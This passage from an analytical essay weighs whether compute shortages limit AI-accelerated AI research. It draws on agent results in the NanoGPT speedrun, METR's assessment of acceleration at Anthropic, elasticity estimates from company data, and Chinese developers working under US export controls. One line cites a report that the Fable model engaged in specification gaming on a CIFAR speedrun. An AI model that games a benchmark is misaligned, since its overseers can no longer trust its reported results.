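Many of the growth models assume that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research labour. In Cunningham and Shetty's account, extra copies of an agent soon add almost nothing, however many chips are available to run them. A new AI model that can find harder improvements brings a jump in progress, and then progress returns to the human pace. They think overall progress may still look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries make new improvements possible for agents to find.

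In this model, self-improvement can sustain itself if each generation, without human help, improves the next by more than the previous one improved it. This depends on how many easy improvements remain and how many more come within reach each time the agent gets better. Cunningham and Shetty leave out the computing needed for experiments, so a shortage of chips could stop self-improvement even if plenty of improvements were within reach.

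METR's results fit the model only partly. The older agents levelled off early, as the model predicts. The newer ones kept improving the code as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of spending adding roughly the same speedup. Those returns are much worse than the steady returns to human work, but they don't show a hard ceiling.

### Longer runs and stronger models

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes a larger test from August, in which the company ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Each of the 153 runs had a server with eight H200 chips and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agents started at 3,290 steps, while the best human solution needed 2,600.

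Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which closed 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 only 8%. Fable 5 saved 280 steps in the first day and another 284 over the following week, so its returns fell sharply but it was still finding improvements. The large differences between models also fit the apple-picking account, in which a better model can find improvements that a weaker one can't.

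None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Most models found similar ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes the differences in their results largely to how they ran experiments. Weaker models dropped an idea after one noisy test or a bug they had introduced themselves. Stronger ones repeated tests with borderline results, retried failed ideas after the rest of the code had changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Running experiments well gets more out of each chip, and Davidson's argument that smarter researchers could ease a compute bottleneck depends on this effect.

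However, closing 82% of a known gap is easier than beating a record. The agents knew that a better solution existed, and their training text may have described parts of it. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs of most models and continued only the most promising ones, which makes the results look better than a typical run would. In Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, agents given 2.7 days on eight H100s recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

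Agents have also beaten human records. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 had finished in 2,930 steps, compared with a human best of 2,990. The two-week project, which also used GPT-5.5, took about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours, or roughly ten weeks of computing on one eight-chip server. By August, the best human solution took 330 fewer steps than the agent's.

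Some newer models do more than adjust settings. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that Fable introduced new changes in a speedrun on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled images. These included changes to the network's pooling layers and to the code that runs on the chip. In the same speedrun, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule.

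### Production code and the ceiling on utilisation

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve showed in 2025 that such work can improve production systems. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests them and builds on the best. It sped up an important kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Cunningham and Shetty write that a better scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

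The 23% faster kernel cut total training time by only 1% because training involves many other operations. This implies that the kernel took up about 5% of the total time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than 5%. A 1% saving is still worthwhile on a budget of billions of dollars, but it is a small step towards the doublings that an intelligence explosion needs.

More recent gains on well-optimised code are similar in size. In January 2026, a system called TTT-Discover improved on the best human version of a kernel by more than 15%. The kernel is used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Much larger speedups usually mean the starting code was slow. In one benchmark, an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python with calls to a standard library.

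Cunningham and colleagues warn that running the same arithmetic faster can bring only a limited gain. Code that already runs at half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. At 30% of peak, the figure in the earlier example of a large run, the limit is 3.3 times. However good an AI system is at writing kernels, it can make this gain only once on a given set of chips.

The ceiling applies to each kind of work separately, and new kinds can start far below it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long inputs, for which the original transformer needed so much memory that its chips would have done almost no useful arithmetic. Redesigning attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text, made long inputs practical. In mixture-of-experts models, by contrast, the difficulty is that chips must exchange data at every layer. NVIDIA explains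 that once these exchanges take longer than the arithmetic they overlap with, adding chips no longer increases speed.

Even so, a reader commented on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, the essay's earlier version, that large training runs have used about the same fraction of peak speed for years. The reader concludes that such work has yielded a gain of about 2×, well below the essay's upper estimate of 20×. To reconcile these views, Gundlach suggests that much of this work makes larger models possible but doesn't reduce the resources existing ones need.

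Methods that let a model learn with fewer operations have no comparable known limit. Gundlach estimates that faster execution contributed only about 1.1× to the NanoGPT speedrun's gains between 2024 and 2026, and that nearly all the rest came from needing fewer FLOPs. He expects these gains to run out eventually, but thinks several more factors of ten are possible first. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining*, contributors also cut the training time of a model for data tables from 74 minutes to less than one minute on a single chip, partly by using 22 times fewer data sets.

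### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model, trains it for about five minutes on one H100 and keeps the change if the loss falls. Over about two days it tried some 700 changes and kept around 20. Together, the changes it kept reduced the training time nanochat needs to match the full GPT-2 by about 11%. The gains therefore carried over from the small model to a larger one, though the larger one is still tiny by current standards.

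Most of the changes were adjustments to existing settings. These included new random seeds, which are unlikely to help any other model. Cunningham and Shetty quote Karpathy as saying that the improvements are real but not yet novel research.

Evidence from the speedrun suggests that its methods lose little of their benefit in moderately larger models. Gundlach finds that they give similar gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion weights, although the gains are slightly smaller in the larger model. But Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the methods probably won't scale.

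Muon, an optimizer that people developed in the speedrun in October 2024, is the best example of a method that carried over to much larger models. It cut the record time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train models including Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. A small, fixed set of machines was enough to find a method that works in some of the largest open models.

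No agent's contribution to the speedrun has yet been adopted as widely. The maintainer told METR that the agents' changes were "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. Checking whether a change works at large scale is also much more expensive than finding it. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, but METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on computing before it knows how a new pre-training method affects a frontier model.

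## Company data on whether researchers can replace computing power

Each attempt at the NanoGPT speedrun costs so little that contributors have rarely had to choose between more people and more chips. AI companies make that choice every year, so their spending is some evidence of how easily one can replace the other.

### How compute per worker followed prices

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution from the records of four companies through 2024: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 company-years in their tables, but their date ranges add up to 25.

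They assume that each company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. In that case the CES formula implies a simple relationship:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution. Each company has its own constant, so σ is estimated from changes within each company over time, not from lasting differences between companies.

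The data are rough. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from sales or product staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using, divided by the number of FLOPs they can perform.

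With raw compute as the input, the estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58. This means that when labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, compute per worker rises about sixfold. With an elasticity that high, limited compute would not put a ceiling on research effort.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training runs. (They allow for smaller runs. If a run one thousandth the size is informative enough, the company can do a thousand times as many, but a constant factor like this doesn't affect σ.) The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier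 experiments grows with them.

### Why the same data give opposite answers

A made-up company shows how both results can come from the same records. Over several years, these things change:

| Quantity | Change |
|---|---|
| Wage | 2× |
| Price of a FLOP | one fifth |
| Compute for the largest training run | 1,000× |
| Research compute | 1,000× |
| Staff | 2.6× |

Labour has become ten times as expensive relative to a FLOP, and compute per worker has risen about 380-fold. The company has apparently responded to cheaper compute by using much more of it, with an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of ln 380 ÷ ln 10, or about 2.6.

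Computing can also be measured in near-frontier experiments rather than FLOPs. Each experiment now needs 1,000 times as many FLOPs as before, at a fifth of the price per FLOP, so it costs 200 times as much. Relative to a worker, it has become 100 times as expensive. Yet the company runs as many of these experiments as it used to, and the number per worker has fallen only 2.6-fold. The mix of experiments and workers has therefore changed little compared with their relative price, which gives an elasticity of substitution of ln 2.6 ÷ ln 100, or about 0.2.

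The disagreement is about what researchers gained from the extra compute. If a FLOP was as useful for research in 2024 as in 2014, companies bought vastly more compute because it was cheap. But if experiments had to grow with the models, companies were spending more and more on the same number of experiments because they couldn't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with other samples and methods:

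| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the experiments column, but 0.89 is below 1 and 2.58 is above it. The practical difference is small, since an elasticity of 0.89 with equal weights would still allow research effort to rise about 300-fold. Still, the finding of easy substitution depends on how one prices a chip.

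The regression also overstates how interchangeable labour and compute are, because it treats all growth in compute purchases as a response to price. Companies bought far more compute after 2020 partly because they had learned that large models work, and they would probably have done so even if prices had fallen more slowly. The correction using local wages removes only influences that are unrelated to wages in the company's city.

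### The missing figure for research compute

Research compute is the least reliable figure in the data. No company publishes it by year, so Whitfill and Wu estimated it from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

In March 2026, Denain and Wu of Epoch AI estimated that only 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 research computing budget went to the final training runs of released models. Everything else therefore used about nine times as much computing power as those runs, instead of a third as much. The ratio was about 3.4 for MiniMax and about 7 for Z.ai. The two sources probably define "training" differently, since a training budget can include unreleased models and large trial runs.

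If research compute was always nine times training compute, every company-year is wrong by the same factor, and the regression's constant absorbs the error. A change in that ratio between 2014 and 2024 would matter, but an estimate for a single year can't show whether one occurred.

Suppose that in the made-up company research compute grew only 100-fold while the largest training run grew 1,000-fold. The elasticity for raw compute would fall from 2.6 to 1.6, and the elasticity for experiments would rise from 0.2 to 0.7. A tenfold change in the unobserved ratio of research compute to the largest training run would thus bring the two estimates much closer together. Whitfill and Wu warn in a footnote that the experiments estimate could be badly wrong because a fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data.

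The fixed ratio also leaves headcount as the only quantity to explain, because research compute is always one third of training compute and the regression controls for training compute. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that, for training runs of a given size, companies didn't employ noticeably fewer people in years when labour was relatively expensive. It doesn't directly show what happens to research when compute for experiments is scarce.

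The raw-compute version's result changes a lot when Whitfill and Wu control for training compute. They count this against that version, arguing that the control should make no difference if the version were right. But they calculated research compute from training compute, so with data this noisy the control could change the result even if raw compute were the correct input. Neither estimate is strong enough to change anyone's view much.

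### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The company data end before AI did much research. The best evidence on the later period is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

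METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR says this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

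The doubling warrants caution for two more reasons. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which would make a return to normal look like a speedup. The tasks in the index also have answers that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on such tasks.

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

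METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public. Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety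 research.

Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that there is a stronger case than the public one. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

### How much faster the researchers must be

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup for the people doing the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

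Capability grows through both larger training runs and better methods. If training compute grew no faster than before, methods must account for all of the acceleration. Suppose methods used to contribute 60% of progress. For overall progress to become twice as fast, methods would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast, since 0.6 × 2.7 + 0.4 is about 2. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

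Better methods need both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally and the elasticity of substitution is 1, labour must increase by the square of the increase in speed, so a 2- to 3-fold speedup requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to perhaps 10-fold because the easy ideas are gone after months of faster progress. A 10-fold uplift here means that AI helps as much as if every employee did everything ten times as fast, including thinking and going to meetings.

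In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model estimated their uplift at about 12-fold on average, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This is suspiciously close to Cotra's figure. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that if the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic came with no drop in quality, standard economic models all imply an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone (Kwa 2026), though others at METR disagree.

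The same arithmetic shows what the doubling can reveal about bottlenecks. With equal weights on labour and compute, and with AI affecting only labour, this is how much uplift a given speedup in research would require:

| Elasticity of substitution | Uplift needed for research twice as fast | Uplift needed for 2.7 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than any finite amount | impossible |
| 0.67 | 6× | about 20× |
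| 0.83 | 4.5× | 9× |
| 1 | 4× | 7× |

An elasticity of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, because at that value no amount of labour could have produced the speedup. The higher values all remain possible. Choosing between 0.67 and 1 requires knowing whether the true uplift at Anthropic is closer to 20 or to 7, which Slack polls can't establish.

Davidson (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. If compute were a strong bottleneck, faster growth in labour would make little difference while compute kept growing at its old pace. Anthropic's labour grew faster and its compute growth did not speed up, yet progress roughly doubled, so Davidson considers the strong view refuted. He always found bottlenecks that appear somewhat later more plausible, and the doubling doesn't rule them out. The doubling is also weak evidence about methods that help only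 in larger training runs, since Anthropic's runs kept growing.

Davidson nonetheless thinks a self-sustaining loop is more likely than he did before, mainly because a moderate rise on the capabilities index brought a large rise in research labour. This means a higher value of s, the response of research effort to capability, in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, provided that experiments don't hold the extra labour back. He calls the overall evidence far from overwhelming.

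### How far Anthropic's compute grew in the same months

Davidson's argument holds only if compute kept growing at its old pace, and METR established this only for training compute, not for the compute used for experiments. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic was using more chips throughout.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, builds an objection on this gap. If AI lets researchers produce several times as many ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them several times as many chips to test those ideas on. In a model that Tadepalli takes from Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to

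labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles research compute, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute. On the same chips, AI would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times if the full 80% were due to AI.

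It is fair to credit AI for the compute as well when explaining why Anthropic sped up, because the company moved chips to research only after AI had made researchers more productive. But a company that can't get more chips wouldn't get the 36%.

Tadepalli assumes that extra research compute is available at a constant cost, but concedes this is probably false. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and paying customers, and each further increase is likely to cost more than the last. AI's share would climb back to 80% if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Demand for Anthropic's products is high enough that a steep increase isn't absurd. The answer depends on how the company allocated its chips from October 2025 to October 2026, which it hasn't published.

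METR's finding about the next twelve months has the same limitation. A company whose chip supply keeps growing may well expect no shortage of compute for experiments, but its forecast would be different if deliveries stopped.

Whether progress is due to AI or to compute matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, meeting it requires progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If Tadepalli's split is right, the case for AI as the cause is weaker than METR's 80% suggests.

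### OpenAI's computing bill for AI researchers

OpenAI has published less about its overall speed but more about how much computing its AI researchers use. The share of its research compute going to internal coding models rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Since a share can't exceed 100%, these models must have used 1% or less at the start. The share can't keep growing at that rate for long, however many chips OpenAI has.

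At first, running more AI researchers takes little compute away from experiments. If the researchers' share of compute rises from 0.1% to 10%, the compute left for everything else falls by about a tenth. If it rises from 10% to 50%, what is left falls by almost half. A company can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once if its hardware is growing, but otherwise it has to trade one for the other.

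Greenblatt's formula suggests that if AI did all the research and labour were proportional to the chips running it, progress would be fastest with 55% of research compute running the AI researchers and 45% running their experiments. Raising the researchers' share from 10% to 55% would halve the compute for experiments but still speed up research by about 87%. Beyond 55%, moving more chips from experiments to researchers would slow research down, and only better models or more efficient inference would help.

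The November instalment of *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. That would buy 16 hours of human work at the $150 an hour METR assumed for the speedrun. If a thousand researchers each used that much on 250 working days a year, the annual bill would be $600 million, about an eighth of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on all research compute in 2024. List prices overstate what the computing costs OpenAI to provide, but they are a better guide to the revenue it gives up when chips are scarce, because customers would have paid roughly that much for the same output.

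These bills show that OpenAI values AI labour enough to divert a lot of computing from other uses. They are not evidence that the labour replaces experiments, since an AI researcher that thinks of more things to try may well need to run more experiments.

### Asking researchers, and testing them

Tadepalli quotes one Anthropic employee as saying that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another as saying that AI lets them run many more experiments at the same time. A third told METR that writing code was no longer a bottleneck, which left only ideas and compute.

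These remarks suggest that for this group AI and experiment compute are complements, at least in the short run. They don't show how severe the compute shortage is, since almost any researcher would like more chips. Whether compute is the main shortage also depends on the kind of work. On the speedrun, where tests take little compute, a leading contributor was short of ideas instead.

A randomised experiment could directly measure how easily researchers can replace computing power, which interviews and spending records can't do. Whitfill and Wu say they plan trials to estimate this elasticity, and Whitfill and Anson Ho have proposed experiments of this kind. Companies choose their mix of people and chips for many reasons at once, whereas a trial would assign chips to researchers at random and compare how much progress they make.

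Small changes would not be informative enough. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers on the same chips speeds up research by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1, and normal variation between teams would swamp that difference. A trial would have to change the ratio of labour to compute by a factor of ten or more. Since few companies can hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment, the easier way is to give some teams a tenth of their usual compute:

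| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% of normal |
| 0.67 | 23% |
| 0.83 | 28% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2.58 | 46% |

The weight on compute also affects these percentages. To separate the two effects, the trial would also need teams with normal compute but fewer people or fewer AI agents. Even then, distinguishing 0.83 from 1 would take many teams.

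Such a trial would set a company back, because the teams with little compute would presumably get less done for months. It would also have to involve work that matters for the largest models. If the teams only improved small models, a tenth of the compute might be enough, and the result would be too optimistic about progress at the frontier. Three months may also be too short for people to learn to work with few chips, which would make the result too pessimistic about a company whose stock of chips stayed fixed for years.

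## Developers without access to the newest chips

US export controls provide a rough natural experiment on how much AI progress depends on hardware. No company has published a controlled version, in which some of its teams get a tenth of their usual computing. Chinese companies employ capable researchers and read the same papers as everyone else, but they have fewer and older chips than their US rivals. If progress depended mainly on hardware, they should have fallen further behind as US companies bought more of it.

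In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading AI chips. Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions with slower links between chips, and the government barred those a year later. In December 2025 the government said it would license sales of the H200, an H100 with more memory. But in October 2026, TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* called it unlikely that the US would export many Nvidia chips or that China would let them in. Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that gives such companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already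 serve these companies have 90 days to comply, so the models released so far came out before the rule had much effect.

### What DeepSeek did with its H800s

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s. That is about one fiftieth of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example of a large run. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model is a mixture of experts with 671 billion weights, of which only 37 billion work on each token. Training takes about six FLOPs per active weight per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

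6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's model used only some of its weights on each token. Using all of them would have taken 18 times as much computation. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and can be processed about twice as fast by the H800 chip.

The slow links were a bigger problem, because a mixture of experts has to send each token to whichever chips hold the right experts. DeepSeek let each token go to at most four servers and wrote code that moved data while the chips were computing. On every chip, 20 of the 132 processors handled only communication.

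Pre-training took just under two months and used 2.66 million chip-hours. That works out to about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's 16-bit peak, so the slow links didn't leave the chips unusually idle.

Two shorter stages bring the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. The total covers only those three stages, so it leaves out experiments, failed runs and salaries. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up between 10% and 23% of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek was similar, its research computing cost roughly $25 million to $58 million, which is still only about 1% of what they think OpenAI spent in 2024.

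### Newer models and the chips behind them

DeepSeek is moving to Chinese chips, starting with running models, which is easier than training them. It now runs a recent model, V4.1-Flash, on Huawei's Ascend chips, and published the software it uses to do this in December 2026, as Chu (2026) reports in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. A Huawei-led team has also post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion weights on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. But Feng (2026) writes in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers are still struggling with training.

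A Huawei researcher has complained that the company's own software makes its Ascend chips difficult and unstable to use, according to TechRadar. DeepSeek nonetheless reportedly plans to train its next main model on them (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 on H800s. It has since gone further with short number formats by training a reasoning model to run on 4-bit numbers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Yicai Global's *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* reports that Z.ai improved on GLM-5.2 by keeping its base model and doing much more post-training. This avoids the compute needed for a new pre-training run but increases the compute used for post-training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites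 an estimate that post-training will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

These developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek blamed its V3.2 model's narrower general knowledge on using fewer FLOPs in training. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders as tempering expectations in January 2026. That month, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the company's computing, whereas OpenAI could put a massive amount into next-generation research.

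### The gap in months

The most recent estimate puts the best Chinese model about three months behind proprietary models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how long ago a proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. (Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download.) By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December.

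Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI report that found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5.

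| Estimate | Chinese models | Lag behind US models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months at release, 3 in early December |

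Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, which makes its estimate more trustworthy than DeepSeek's.

Kimi K3 also did badly on a task that is hard to prepare for, a simulated attack on a company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

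All of these estimates compare public releases, which favours the Chinese companies. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic tend to wait months. The true gap is therefore probably longer than three months.

### The trend as the hardware gap grew

The hardware gap between US and Chinese developers has grown. Epoch AI's largest estimate for a US training run rises from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in 2023 to 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025. Its estimates for the leading Chinese models of 2025 range from 3.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵, all below GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

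The gap in months didn't grow with it. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the difference in scores on LiveBench, a popular test, shrank from 15% early in 2026 to 3% after a DeepSeek release in September, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). CAISI's trend lines show a fairly steady gap of eight months.

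When the leading developers are speeding up, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in capability. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average four months behind closed ones in early 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had led the best Chinese models by about 9 points at the end of 2025, so the gap in points had hardly changed even though the gap in months had apparently shrunk a lot.

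### Why a tenth of the compute doesn't mean years of delay

A developer with less compute can match an older model once methods have become efficient enough to make up the difference. If everyone has the same methods, the wait is

lag in years = ln(ratio of compute) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

A developer with a tenth of the compute would lag by 2.1 years if efficiency tripled every year, and by one year if it rose tenfold. A lag of seven months would require efficiency to rise 52-fold every year, far above the central estimates from past models. Chinese developers have evidently had other help, or better methods than their rivals.

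One likely source is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers dispute that distillation explains their progress. Reuters quotes a US official who calls it the main reason the gap narrowed, and two people familiar with the Chinese companies who call it one factor among several.

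Epoch AI's compute estimates give a rough idea of how much compute distillation might save. Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and GPT-5 took about 16 times as much. At 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, GPT-5 should have been about 18 points ahead, but it was only 5 points ahead. Taken literally, these figures mean Moonshot used its compute seven times as efficiently as OpenAI. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and Kimi came out three months later, but some of the sevenfold difference could come from Moonshot training on the outputs of US models and so benefiting indirectly from American compute.

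Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. US companies put safeguards on the public versions of their models, so outsiders would have had few good examples of hacking to copy.

Chinese companies have also had more chips than the rules were meant to allow. The research firm SemiAnalysis finds that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At roughly a kilowatt or more per chip, that is on the order of a million chips, hundreds of times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Chinese companies also rented chips abroad. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips. If that is right, it is more direct evidence that hardware matters than the comparisons between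 countries.

Published research was a third source of help, and a legal one. Google's laboratories developed both the transformer and the Chinchilla ratio of training data to model size, and DeepSeek and Moonshot could adopt them without paying for the original experiments.

Chinese companies also have disadvantages other than the chip shortage, which make the shortage look more harmful than it is. According to Qian, DeepSeek had one twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies pay about an eighth of US salaries. Qian adds that the compute shortage itself makes it harder to attract researchers, since they have less freedom to try out ideas.

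Access to chips also doesn't guarantee that a developer's models will be near the frontier. Amazon, which faces no export controls, released its open-weight model Ergo in December 2026. Ergo was 175 days behind on Raschka's measure, almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release.

### Catching up and leading

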